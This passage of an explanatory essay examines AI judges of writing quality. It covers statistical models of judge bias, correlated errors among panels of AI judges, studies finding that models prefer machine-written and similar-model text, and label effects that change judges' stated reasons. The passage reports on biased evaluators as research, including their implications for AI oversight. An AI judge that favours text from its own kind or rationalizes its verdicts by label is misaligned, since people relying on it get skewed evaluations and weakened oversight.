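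The sample used to check an AI judge against humans can also be too small. In *Joules-to-GDP*, the judge agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons (72%), about as often as GDPval's experts agreed with each other. With so few comparisons, the true agreement rate could plausibly be between 55% and 84%. The 72% figure also doesn't show whether the judge favoured the AI's work in most of the nine disagreements.

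### A simple model of the judge's choice

Even with a fair human sample, a win rate mixes the quality of the texts with the habits of the judge. One equation is enough to show how:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β*(*q* + *b*)

Here *p* is the probability that the judge picks the AI text. The left side is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, which is zero when *p* is 50% and positive when *p* is higher. The quality gap *q* is positive if the AI text is better. The machine-text preference *b* is in the same units as *q* and equals the extra quality a human text would need for the judge to be equally likely to pick either text. The judge's consistency *β* is always positive. When *β* is close to zero, the verdict is nearly a coin toss, and when it is large, even a small gap decides almost every comparison.

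The equation is a version of the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians use to rate competitors from the results of their contests. Other papers have added similar terms. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) adds a term for how consistent each AI judge is. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from an underlying human preference score and adds terms for the ways AI judges systematically depart from it.

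If an AI judge prefers the AI text in 80% of pairs, the odds are 4 to 1 and the log-odds are 1.39, so *β*(*q* + *b*) = 1.39. Many combinations of *β*, *q* and *b* give that result, as these invented values show.

| What is going on | *β* | *q* | *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI text is much better and the judge is unbiased | 1 | 1.39 | 0 |
| The texts are equally good and the judge favours machine text | 1 | 0 | 1.39 |
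| The human text is better and the judge strongly favours machine text | 1 | −0.61 | 2 |
| The AI text is slightly better and the judge is unbiased and very consistent | 5 | 0.28 | 0 |

More verdicts would make the 80% more precise but would not show which row is true. Xu and colleagues prove this for a fuller model in which each text has its own quality and a visible feature *x*, such as elaborate wording. The judge's bias towards that feature is *c*. Adding *δx* to each text's quality and subtracting *δ* from *c* leaves every predicted verdict unchanged. The proof also covers a preference for machine text, if *x* is 1 for machine text and 0 for human text.

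They also checked the result on 48 sets of comparisons by real AI judges. The model fitted the verdicts equally well whatever bias they assumed, even with 26 times as many comparisons. So when a researcher tries to correct a win rate using only the judge's verdicts, the answer comes from an assumption about how quality and style are related.

Researchers can measure a judge's bias directly by having it compare two versions of the same content, so that quality cancels out. Xu and colleagues did this with a terse and an elaborate version of each answer. To measure a preference for machine text, researchers could ask a model to rewrite an expert's text without changing what it says. This could work for a list of side effects, but the wording of a short story is part of its quality, so rewriting it would change *q* as well.

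### What expert verdicts add

Suppose experts compare the same pairs and split 50–50. Their log-odds are zero, so if they have no bias of their own, *q* is zero too. Bias could then explain all of the 80% win rate from the AI judge.

If the experts instead prefer the AI text 60% of the time, the gap between their 60% and the judge's 80% is harder to interpret. The experts' log-odds are 0.41, and the judge's are about 3.4 times as large. An unbiased judge that was 3.4 times as consistent as the experts would produce this difference. Experts are often inconsistent. When Patwardhan and colleagues had a second group of experts look at comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, 23% of the ratings put GPT-5's work ahead. A larger lead from an AI judge therefore does not by itself show that the judge is biased, or that the AI is further ahead than the experts realised.

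AI judges can exaggerate the gap between better and worse work. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of language models on decisions that European executives face, found that an AI judge's scores correlated with human scores better than the human scores did with each other, but the judge overrated the best models and underrated the worst. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), an AI judge and a human rater both preferred the cleaned-up version of a program in at least 18 of 20 pairs, but the gap between versions was 2.8 times as large in the judge's scores as in the human's. Nearly all of the disagreement was about the raw versions, which suggests that the judge did not stretch the whole scale evenly. There was only one human rater, who may have been wrong.

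In this model, greater consistency cannot explain why the judge prefers the AI text when the experts prefer the human text. Suppose the experts choose the AI text in only 40% of comparisons, which gives log-odds of −0.41, while the judge chooses it in 80%. If the experts are unbiased, *q* is negative, and multiplying it by any positive *β* leaves it negative, so *b* must be large enough to outweigh it. With *β* equal to 1 for both the experts and the judge, *b* is about 1.8.

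That argument assumes the same quality gap in every pair. The AI text could instead be slightly better in 60 of 100 pairs (*q* = 0.2) and far worse in the other 40 (*q* = −3). Experts with *β* = 1 would then choose the AI text about 35% of the time, because they often miss small differences but rarely miss large ones. An unbiased judge that almost never erred would choose it 60% of the time. A reversal in the averages is therefore evidence of bias unless the human text's wins are much larger than its losses. Researchers can check this by asking the experts how big each difference is.

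Correlations are a poor substitute for comparing verdicts in this way. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), the scores of 16 experts had an average correlation of 0.158 with each other, while an AI judge's scores had a correlation of 0.715 with the experts' average. This comparison favors the judge, because averaging removes much of the experts' random error. A fairer benchmark is each expert's correlation with the average of the other fifteen, which would be about 0.34 if all the experts were equally correlated. The judge still exceeds that, but it could add the same bonus to the score of every AI text without changing its correlation with the experts across those texts, so a high correlation there gives no information about *b*.

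Experts have biases too. They may dislike machine prose when they recognise it, and they can sometimes recognise it even when the author's name is removed. Patwardhan and colleagues warn that their graders could sometimes have guessed the author, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Expectations can also distort ratings. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports that users' evaluations of language models reflected their expectations more than the models' performance.

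In the example of the 50–50 split, suppose the experts had a bias against machine text of 0.5 units and a *β* of 1. The AI text would then be better by 0.5, and the AI judge's bias would be 0.89 instead of 1.39. Comparing an AI judge with experts shows only the difference between their biases. Researchers can check for expert bias by asking the experts, after each verdict, which text they think a machine wrote. If the experts mark down human texts that they wrongly take for machine-written, their preference depends at least partly on who they think wrote the text.

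### Whether more judges help

Researchers often respond to doubts about one AI judge by using a panel. This works well if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose each judge's error has variance *σ*² and the errors of any two judges have correlation *ρ*. The average of *n* judges' scores then has an error variance of

*σ*²[*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*]

Adding judges shrinks only the second term. If *σ*² is 1 and the errors are independent, ten judges reduce the variance to 0.1. If *ρ* is 0.6, they reduce it only to 0.64, and no number of judges can bring it below 0.6. The number of independent judges that would give the same variance is *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*], which is about 1.6 for ten judges with a correlation of 0.6.

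Averaging the scores of several AI judges does not reduce a preference for machine text that they all share, because the average of identical biases is the same bias. A majority vote can increase the AI text's win rate further. Suppose an AI text and a human text are equally good, but nine judges each choose the AI text 80% of the time because they share a preference for machine text. If their other errors are independent, the majority will choose the AI text 98% of the time.

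*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. In a second dataset, of 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

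Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well applicants' résumés fitted job descriptions, which is closer to a matter of taste. They subtracted a human rating from each model's rating and measured how strongly the differences correlated between models. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65. Careless human ratings may explain part of this, because each one makes all the models appear wrong in the same direction.

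Shared mistakes also affect which models a judge rates highly. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, that model overrated less accurate models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong. This is a problem for claims of superhuman work, which may depend on the judge recognising something better than it could produce.

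Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right. Two independent models with 90% accuracy, for example, agree on at least 81% of questions. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this by measuring similarity as (*c*<sub>obs</sub> − *c*<sub>exp</sub>) / (1 − *c*<sub>exp</sub>), where *c*<sub>obs</sub> is the observed agreement and *c*<sub>exp</sub> is the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. The measure uses the probability that each model gives to every answer, so two models that are wrong in different ways do not count as similar.

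Goel and colleagues then had nine AI judges mark written answers from 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. A judge can therefore be biased even when its own work is excluded from the contest. The researchers also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, but did not establish why.

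Newer models still tend to make the same errors as one another when they act as judges. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers with trusted labels. The correlation between the judges' errors was 0.56 on one set of pairs and 0.60 on another. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports a study at Apple in which nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. A panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering made their errors more alike.

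Repeated votes from one model add even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found error correlations between 0.66 and 0.97 in panels of copies of the same model. With one small model, using five votes instead of one raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) had AI judges predict the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows customers two versions of something and records which does better. The judges agreed with each other three to four times as strongly as they agreed with the real results.

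| Study | Panel | Votes | Equivalent independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Nine models from seven families | 9 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Five small open models, each with two prompts | 10 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Six leading models and five small ones | 11 | 3.8 |
| *The Judge Knows When It Knows* | Repeated votes by one AI judge | 16 | 1.9–2.6 |

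The last column measures independence, not accuracy, and weak judges can make different mistakes simply because they make more of them. On the set of pairs behind the third and fourth rows, a majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the more varied panel of eleven.

Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings that differ from the official label, since Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and many of the sentences were ambiguous. But even on items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges were worth only about 2.7 independent votes. People's errors also overlap, but Kohli estimates that ten human votes are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, about twice as many as the AI panel provided.

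AI judges also differ considerably from one another. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) used language models to measure features of texts such as evasiveness, and the scores of two leading models had a correlation of only 0.61. Newer models agreed with each other more than older ones did, but their scores came no closer to a traditional measure of evasive language. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) likewise found more agreement between models from 2026 than between models from 2024. The newer models in that study were also more often large commercial ones, so it could not separate the effect of age from that of size.

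A panel can remove some bias because the judges differ. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) combined two to five judges to rate sentiment and toxicity. Average bias fell with each added judge, most with the second and less with each later one. This would be expected if some of the judges' biases run in opposite directions and cancel, leaving the biases they share. *CARE* (2026) tries to model these shared biases directly, as hidden influences such as wordiness that sway all the judges.

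The shared part can be substantial. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) had four AI judges assess whether medical answers dealt properly with gaps in the information. On 50 items, all four were more lenient than the stricter of two independent clinicians, by 14 to 32 percentage points. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), AI judges gave lower average scores than people in 31 of 35 comparisons. Leniency or harshness that applies equally to both texts in a pair doesn't change the win rate. The *b* in the model is only the part that favours the machine's text over the human's, so measuring it requires experts to judge both kinds of text.

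## Why AI judges favour machine-written text

Premise (4) of the argument for an AI-judged claim is that the judge's errors do not favour machine text. Laurito, Davis and colleagues tested this in *AI–AI bias* (2025) by showing language models two descriptions of the same thing, one by a person and one by a language model, and asking them to choose.

### One item, two descriptions

Laurito and colleagues collected 109 product descriptions from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 film plot summaries. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Qwen2.5 then wrote competing versions. For the products, GPT-4 first reduced the shop's text to a list of features, and the models wrote from that list. For the papers, the models read everything except the abstract and wrote a new one of roughly the same length, as instructed. Without that instruction, their abstracts were two to three times as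 long as the originals. For the films, they had only the title and the year, so they wrote from memory.

The same five models acted as judges. Their prompts imitated requests people make to AI assistants: recommend one of two products, choose one of two papers for a literature review, or choose a film to buy. The prompts did not mention who had written the descriptions, and each judge saw every pair in both orders. For comparison, 13 research assistants made the same choices without knowing who had written the descriptions, six of them for each kind of item. Of the machine-written descriptions, they saw only those by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and they could say they had no preference.

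| Item | AI writer | People chose the AI version | AI judges chose the AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

These rates are averages over the judges. *AI AI Bias*, the 2024 preprint by Laurito, Davis and colleagues, lists each judge's rates on products and abstracts, though for an older set of models.

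| Judge | GPT-3.5's product texts | GPT-4's product texts | GPT-3.5's abstracts | GPT-4's abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 62% | 88% | 60% | 77% |
| GPT-3.5 | 74% | 89% | 52% | 70% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 79% | 95% | 67% | 82% |
| Llama 3 70B | 64% | 89% | 54% | 82% |
| Llama 3 8B | 70% | 84% | 55% | 73% |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 64% | 83% | 64% | 79% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 67% | 84% | 61% | 71% |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 52% | 53% | 50% | 52% |

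Models from four companies had the same preference, except for the smallest model. Its choices were nearly random, so they could show neither good taste nor bias.

Some of the judges in the published study often picked whichever text came first, as Llama 3.1 did in 73% of product comparisons. Even when each pair is shown in both orders, this habit pulls the rate at which a judge picks AI text towards 50%, which hides part of any real preference. Laurito and colleagues give the example of a judge that picks the first item 80% of the time and picks the AI text in 90% of the remaining cases. Overall, it would pick the AI text only 58% of the time.

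### The case for calling it bias

Laurito and colleagues modelled their design on experiments in which employers received identical job applications under Swedish-sounding and Arab-sounding names. They argue that their judges were choosing between products, papers and films, and that good prose in an advertisement is poor evidence of a good product. If the prose were a real sign of quality, people should respond to it too. So they treat the rate at which people chose items with machine-written descriptions as a plausible upper limit on what quality could explain, and they count the models' preference beyond that rate as bias. They think the most likely explanation, at least in some cases, is a halo effect, in which machine-written prose leads a model to rate the item described more highly.

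The argument is strongest for products. People chose GPT-4's description in a minority of cases, while the AI judges chose it in a large majority. In the *β*(*q* + *b*) model, greater consistency cannot turn a minority preference into a majority one. Buyers who cared only about the product would have split evenly, since both texts described the same product. By that standard people were also biased, towards human prose, but they were 14 points from an even split and the judges were 39 points from it.

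For abstracts and films, people and AI judges mostly had the same preference, which makes the gap between them harder to interpret. The research assistants chose GPT-4's abstracts 61% of the time, and an unbiased judge 2.8 times as consistent would choose them 78% of the time. An abstract is also a sample of how the whole paper is written, so it is reasonable to prefer the better-written one. The preprint described its result for papers as inconclusive. The film summaries may have differed in content as well as style, because the models had no source text.

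The human comparison is the weakest part of the study. Its six research assistants do not represent a market, and Laurito and colleagues call the test preliminary. The preprint's counts also show that the study scored models and people differently. It dropped comparisons in which a model gave no clear answer but kept those in which a person had no preference, which lowered the rate at which people chose machine-written text. Without those answers, people in the preprint chose GPT-4's abstracts 65% of the time instead of 60%. That narrows the gap between people and models for abstracts but does not come close to closing it for products.

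### Newer judges

These experiments used judges from 2023 and 2024, but several later studies have found the same preference. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) reports that AI judges preferred machine summaries to human ones, even when a smaller model had written them. The preference was stronger when the two summaries shared less wording. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), human readers saw little difference in quality between human and AI stories, while an AI judge strongly favoured the AI ones.

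Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, did not find that AI judges favour machine-written text. They used *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells one dull incident on a bus in 99 styles. GPT-4 rewrote the plainest version in 30 of those styles, and 556 people and 13 AI models chose whether Queneau's text, in English translation, or GPT-4's better matched each style. Without author labels, people chose GPT-4's text 55.3% of the time and the AI judges 49.4%. In a second experiment, with 14 models as both writers and judges, the AI text won 54.5% of the time.

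The task may explain the difference. A judge deciding whether a passage is convincing Cockney has a definite criterion, whereas a judge recommending one of two descriptions of the same product has almost nothing but the prose to compare. Queneau's famous book may also have been in the models' training data. Either way, readers can't assume that the preference for machine text is constant and subtract it from every win rate.

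### The judge's own text, or any machine's

Machine-text preference and self-preference call for different remedies. If each judge favoured only its own model's writing, researchers could fix the problem by never letting a model judge itself. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used the data from *AI–AI bias* to find out which it was. Five models had written texts and the same five had judged them, which gives a five-by-five grid of win rates for each kind of item. Żatuchin modelled each rate as

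*y*<sub>ij</sub> = *μ* + *a*<sub>i</sub> + *b*<sub>j</sub> + *γ*[*i* = *j*] + *e*<sub>ij</sub>

where *y*<sub>ij</sub> is the share of comparisons in which judge *j* chose writer *i*'s text over the human one. The average rate is *μ*, *a*<sub>i</sub> is how much all the judges like writer *i*, *b*<sub>j</sub> is how much judge *j* likes machine text in general, and *e*<sub>ij</sub> is noise. The term *γ* applies only where a model judges itself, so it measures the extra favour for its own text.

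That extra favour was 1.3 percentage points for products, −1.0 for abstracts and 5.4 for films. Across all three it was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. To see how easily chance could produce a figure this large, Żatuchin shuffled which judge counted as "self" for each writer in all 120 possible ways, and about 14% of the shuffles gave a result at least as large. The test had a 97% chance of detecting an extra favour of five points. By contrast, every judge chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones between 77% and 95% of the time.

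So the judges shared a preference, and using a judge from another company would have made little difference. Self-preference may be larger in other settings. According to the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business (2026), language models that screen job applicants may favour résumés written by the same model. Żatuchin also reanalysed an experiment by Tan and colleagues (2024), in which models answered questions using two passages, one retrieved from existing documents and one written by a model, and found a 14.8-point preference for a model's own passage. But a passage that a model writes to answer a question repeats the answer the model would already give, so the model may prefer the passage because it agrees with that answer and not because of its style. The same could happen when AI judges assess medical answers or peer reviews, since a judge will tend to rate claims as correct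 when they match what it would say itself.

### Possible causes

One of the first explanations was that models recognise their own writing and prefer it. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had three models summarise news articles and judge the summaries. According to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the models that were better at recognising their own summaries also preferred them more strongly. Self-recognition could explain why a model prefers its own text, but not why Llama and Qwen favoured GPT-4's advertisements. It is also unclear whether models can reliably recognise their own writing. Żatuchin cites later work by Davidson and colleagues and by Bai and colleagues, who found no consistent self-recognition across ten models.

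Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) proposed familiarity instead. A language model gives every word (strictly, every token, which may be part of a word) a probability based on the words before it. Perplexity summarises how surprising a whole text is to the model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*<sub>i</sub>)

Here *n* is the number of tokens and *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability the model gave to token *i*. If every token had a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity is 20, as if the model had chosen among twenty equally likely options each time; with a probability of one half, it is 2. Wataoka and colleagues found that AI judges give higher scores to text with low perplexity, whoever wrote it. A model's own writing has low perplexity for that model almost by definition, because the model mostly picks words it gives a high probability. Other models have learned from much the same material,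 so their writing probably has low perplexity for it too. People choose less predictable words, so a judge of this kind would give their writing lower scores.

A preference for familiar text is consistent with the shared taste that Żatuchin found. It would be a serious defect in a judge of fiction, where a surprising word is often the right one. The evidence for this preference is mostly correlational, though. Clear writing also tends to be predictable, so a judge that rewarded clarity would appear to reward low perplexity.

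AI judges may also mistake polish for quality. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), five AI judges compared plain answers with versions that used headings, bullet points and bold type. On 30 of these pairs, two human readers chose the formatted version 57% of the time, and four of the five AI judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the humans did. With only two readers, the size of the gap is uncertain, but its direction is fairly clear. Thoroughness may have a similar effect, because an AI text that touches on every expected point looks complete even if an expert would have left many of them out.

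Some of this polish does improve the text. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reports that people comparing scientific texts with AI-revised versions tended to find the revised ones clearer and more exciting. Many still preferred the original or had no clear preference, and they disagreed about which version seemed more trustworthy. A judge is therefore right to give some credit for fluency, but giving too much is a bias. Exaggeration seems to matter less than one might expect. Laurito and colleagues noticed in their preprint that the AI product descriptions were overstated, so they tried a second prompt that did not ask for an attractive text. The average rate of preference for GPT-4's descriptions stayed at 83%, and the rate for GPT-3.5's fell from about two-thirds to 61%.

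The last explanation is shared training. Developers refine their models with ratings of answers, and these ratings often come from similar groups of people or from other AI models. A model that has learned to write what raters like will probably favour the same qualities when it judges. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond the Surface* that training two different models on the same data reduced self-preference in both, as one would expect if each had favoured habits that the other lacked. But this later stage of training cannot be the only source of self-preference, because Chen and colleagues also found it in models that had not yet been through that stage, in one case far more than in the finished version.

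Laurito and colleagues raise the less discussed possibility that part of the preference for machine text is ordinary social bias. Human prose carries more traces of the writer's class, nationality and first language than machine prose does, so models may rate it lower if they have absorbed prejudices against some of those groups. Researchers could test this by checking whether the gap is wider for some human writers than for others.

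### The objection that the machine's text is better

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. If a leading model's answers were always better than a weak model's, an excellent judge would always pick them, even if the judge were the leading model itself. A high rate of self-selection is therefore not enough to show bias, so researchers have tried several ways to control for quality.

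Chen and colleagues did it with gold judgments, meaning verdicts from judges that had no text in the contest. They used the combined votes of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Their measure is the win rate a model gives itself minus the win rate the gold judges give it:

bias = E[*σ*(*δ* + *b*) − *σ*(*δ*)]

The quality gap is *δ*, the judge's bias towards its own text is *b*, *σ* converts a score into a probability, and E is the average over all the questions. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, awarded itself 52.3% of its comparisons with Llama-3.1-70B, but the gold judges awarded it 54.5%, so its score above 50% doesn't show favouritism. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, awarded itself 93.0% against the same opponent, close to the gold judges' 92.4%.

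Larger models generally showed little bias on this measure. Among finished versions of Qwen2.5, the bias was 41.7 points for the smallest model, which has half a billion parameters, and 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter model. Style accounted for much of the remaining bias. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both sides' answers in the same "attractive" style, the bias of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points and that of Llama-3.1-70B from 3.3 to 1.4.

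The figure of 41.7 points for a tiny model is suspicious. A model that nearly always writes the worse answer and cannot tell which answer is better will guess, choose its own answer half the time, and appear to have an enormous bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controls for this. It takes questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior and measures how often the judge chooses that answer anyway. It then replaces that answer with another model's wrong or inferior answer to the same question and measures again. Only the difference between the two rates counts as self-preference, because the judge did not write either answer in the second comparison.

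In a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama-3.1-70B voted for its own wrong answers 46.8% of the time, only 7.3 points more often than for other models' wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues used this comparison to repeat four earlier studies, covering 37,448 pairs, and found that about 10% of the self-preference remained. Around half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. In their version of the news-summary experiment by Panickssery and colleagues, the effect reversed, with GPT-4 voting for its own inferior summaries 49% of the time and for other models' about 67%.

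More of the bias remained where quality was harder to check. About 1% of it remained on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 17% for translation, 21% for general requests and 32% for questions designed to tempt models into repeating falsehoods. Older studies therefore greatly overstated self-preference, although models from the Qwen2.5 family, especially the larger ones, still clearly favoured their own answers on several tests.

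*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared only answers of about equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within a quarter of a point. Three human experts grouped answers by quality in deliberately difficult cases and agreed with this classification 79.8% of the time. Yang and colleagues then measured how often each judge chose its own answer in both orders of presentation, and subtracted how often it chose a designated answer in both orders when the two answers came from other models.

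Eight of the twenty models favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74% of equal pairs, 31 points above its baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, 23 points below its baseline. On average, the twenty models favoured their own answers by less than two points. Even these figures may partly reflect the appeal of a model's style rather than self-preference, because the baseline averages over many other models' answers. A model whose style appeals to every judge would appear to favour itself, and one whose style appeals to few would appear to favour others.

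Removing this bias from a model is harder than measuring it. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) altered the internal activity of a small Llama model while it judged summaries. Their best adjustments reversed 97% of the choices in which the model had wrongly preferred its own summary, but also between 47% and 93% of those in which it had rightly preferred its own. A prompt warning the model about self-preference corrected none of the wrong choices.

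These results count against the claim that AI judges mainly favour their own output. They bear much less on premise (4), because every text compared was machine-written and the reference verdicts on open-ended tasks also came from AI models. If all models overrate machine prose to the same degree, the error cancels out and these methods cannot detect it. Detecting it requires human texts and human readers. Laurito and colleagues had both when they found the largest gap reported in *AI–AI bias*.

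### Why a label can reverse the preference

AI judges that choose machine text when they aren't told who wrote it often reject it when they are told. In *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*, which first appeared in 2025, Haverals and Martin showed some participants the correct author of each passage and showed others the two authors' names swapped. The table gives the share of comparisons in which each group chose GPT-4's text.

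| What the label said | People | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct authors | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Authors swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

The passages were the same throughout, so the difference between the last two rows is the effect of the label. This effect was 13.7 points for people and 34.3 points for the AI judges, or 2.5 times as large. All 13 models showed it. The effect persisted when the labels read "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human", so Queneau's reputation was not the cause.

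One of the exercises forbids the letter *e*. GPT-4's version contained nine, while the translation of Queneau's contained none. The AI judges chose GPT-4's version in 29% of trials when it was labelled correctly and in 64% when the label credited a human. People chose it less often when it was credited to a human, in 18% of trials rather than 39%. The AI judges' stated reasons changed along with their verdicts. When they compared the Cockney versions with correct labels, they praised the translator's heavy phonetic spelling as authentic and dismissed GPT-4's version as standard English with some slang. With the labels swapped, they called GPT-4's version natural and the translator's a caricature.

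The two preferences are compatible because they depend on different information. Without a label, a judge has only the prose, and machine prose has the predictability and polish that AI judges tend to reward. With a label, the judge also has a claim about who wrote it. Models are trained on many human claims that machines cannot be truly creative, and Haverals and Martin suggest that they absorbed this prejudice in training. People can show the same combination of preferences, as when they enjoy a wine less after learning that it is cheap.

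The label effect is also a reason to doubt that AI judges favour machine text because they recognise it. They mark text down when a label identifies it as machine-written, so one would expect them to do the same if they recognised it without a label. They seem to favour the style without identifying its source.

Chae and colleagues tested whether a judge behaves differently when it believes a text is its own. To keep writing style from affecting the scores, they had ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 sentences. Each model did this 30 times. The choices were distinctive enough for a simple program to identify the model 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The same ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence.

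With authorship hidden, seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same marks, the remaining self-preference was 0.003 points. This counts somewhat against familiarity as a cause, since each model's own pattern of choices should have been the most familiar to it. But all the models chose from the same sentences, so the result is not evidence against a preference for familiar prose.

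Next, Chae and colleagues labelled each selection either "your own selection" or "another language model", whatever its true source. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points relative to the other label. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, and six of them both raised the scores of work labelled as their own and lowered those of work labelled as another model's. The true source had no detectable effect. With research proposals, the "own" label raised scores for novelty and excitement but slightly lowered them for feasibility.

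Naming a human author generally raises a text's score, and naming another AI generally lowers it. AI judges also usually score a text higher when told it is their own work than when told it is another model's. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) reports that AI judges scored texts higher when the filename contained a human name than when it contained a model's name. The effects varied with the document, and Claude scored a text about chess 0.77 points higher when the filename credited a rival model.

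An AI judge may therefore underrate AI work when the texts are labelled by author and overrate it when they are not. Hiding the author, in filenames as well as in the prompt, is still better, but it doesn't remove the judge's preference for certain styles of prose.

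## Fiction and literary style: AI verdicts beside those of writers and readers

Premise (3) of the argument for an AI-judged claim is that the judge's verdicts reflect the standard of quality in the field. Researchers can test this in fiction by giving unattributed stories to both an AI judge and people, then comparing their verdicts. The result depends a good deal on which people they ask.

### Two hundred short stories

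In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi took 100 random stories from WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users write stories from premises that others post. Five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote 20 stories each from another 100 of the forum's premises. An AI judge, Llama 3.3, marked every story from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities. It marked each quality in a fresh session because its marks for different qualities had been too closely correlated in early trials. On a website, 115 people marked the stories on the same scales. The table gives the average marks for eight of the qualities.

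| Quality | People: human stories | People: AI stories | AI judge: human stories | AI judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity overall | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
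| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |

People saw little difference between the two sets. For overall creativity the gap had a *p*-value of .569, which means that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time. Only the differences in elaboration and authenticity were significant at the usual .05 threshold, and an occasional false positive is to be expected in 11 tests. The AI judge gave the AI stories significantly higher averages on all 11 qualities. On six of them, including creativity and originality, it gave every AI story full marks.

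Those full marks would make a win rate very misleading. If someone compared the creativity scores pair by pair, a human story could at best tie with an AI story. A headline writer could then report that human authors never won, even though the judge gave their stories an average of 4.90 out of 5.

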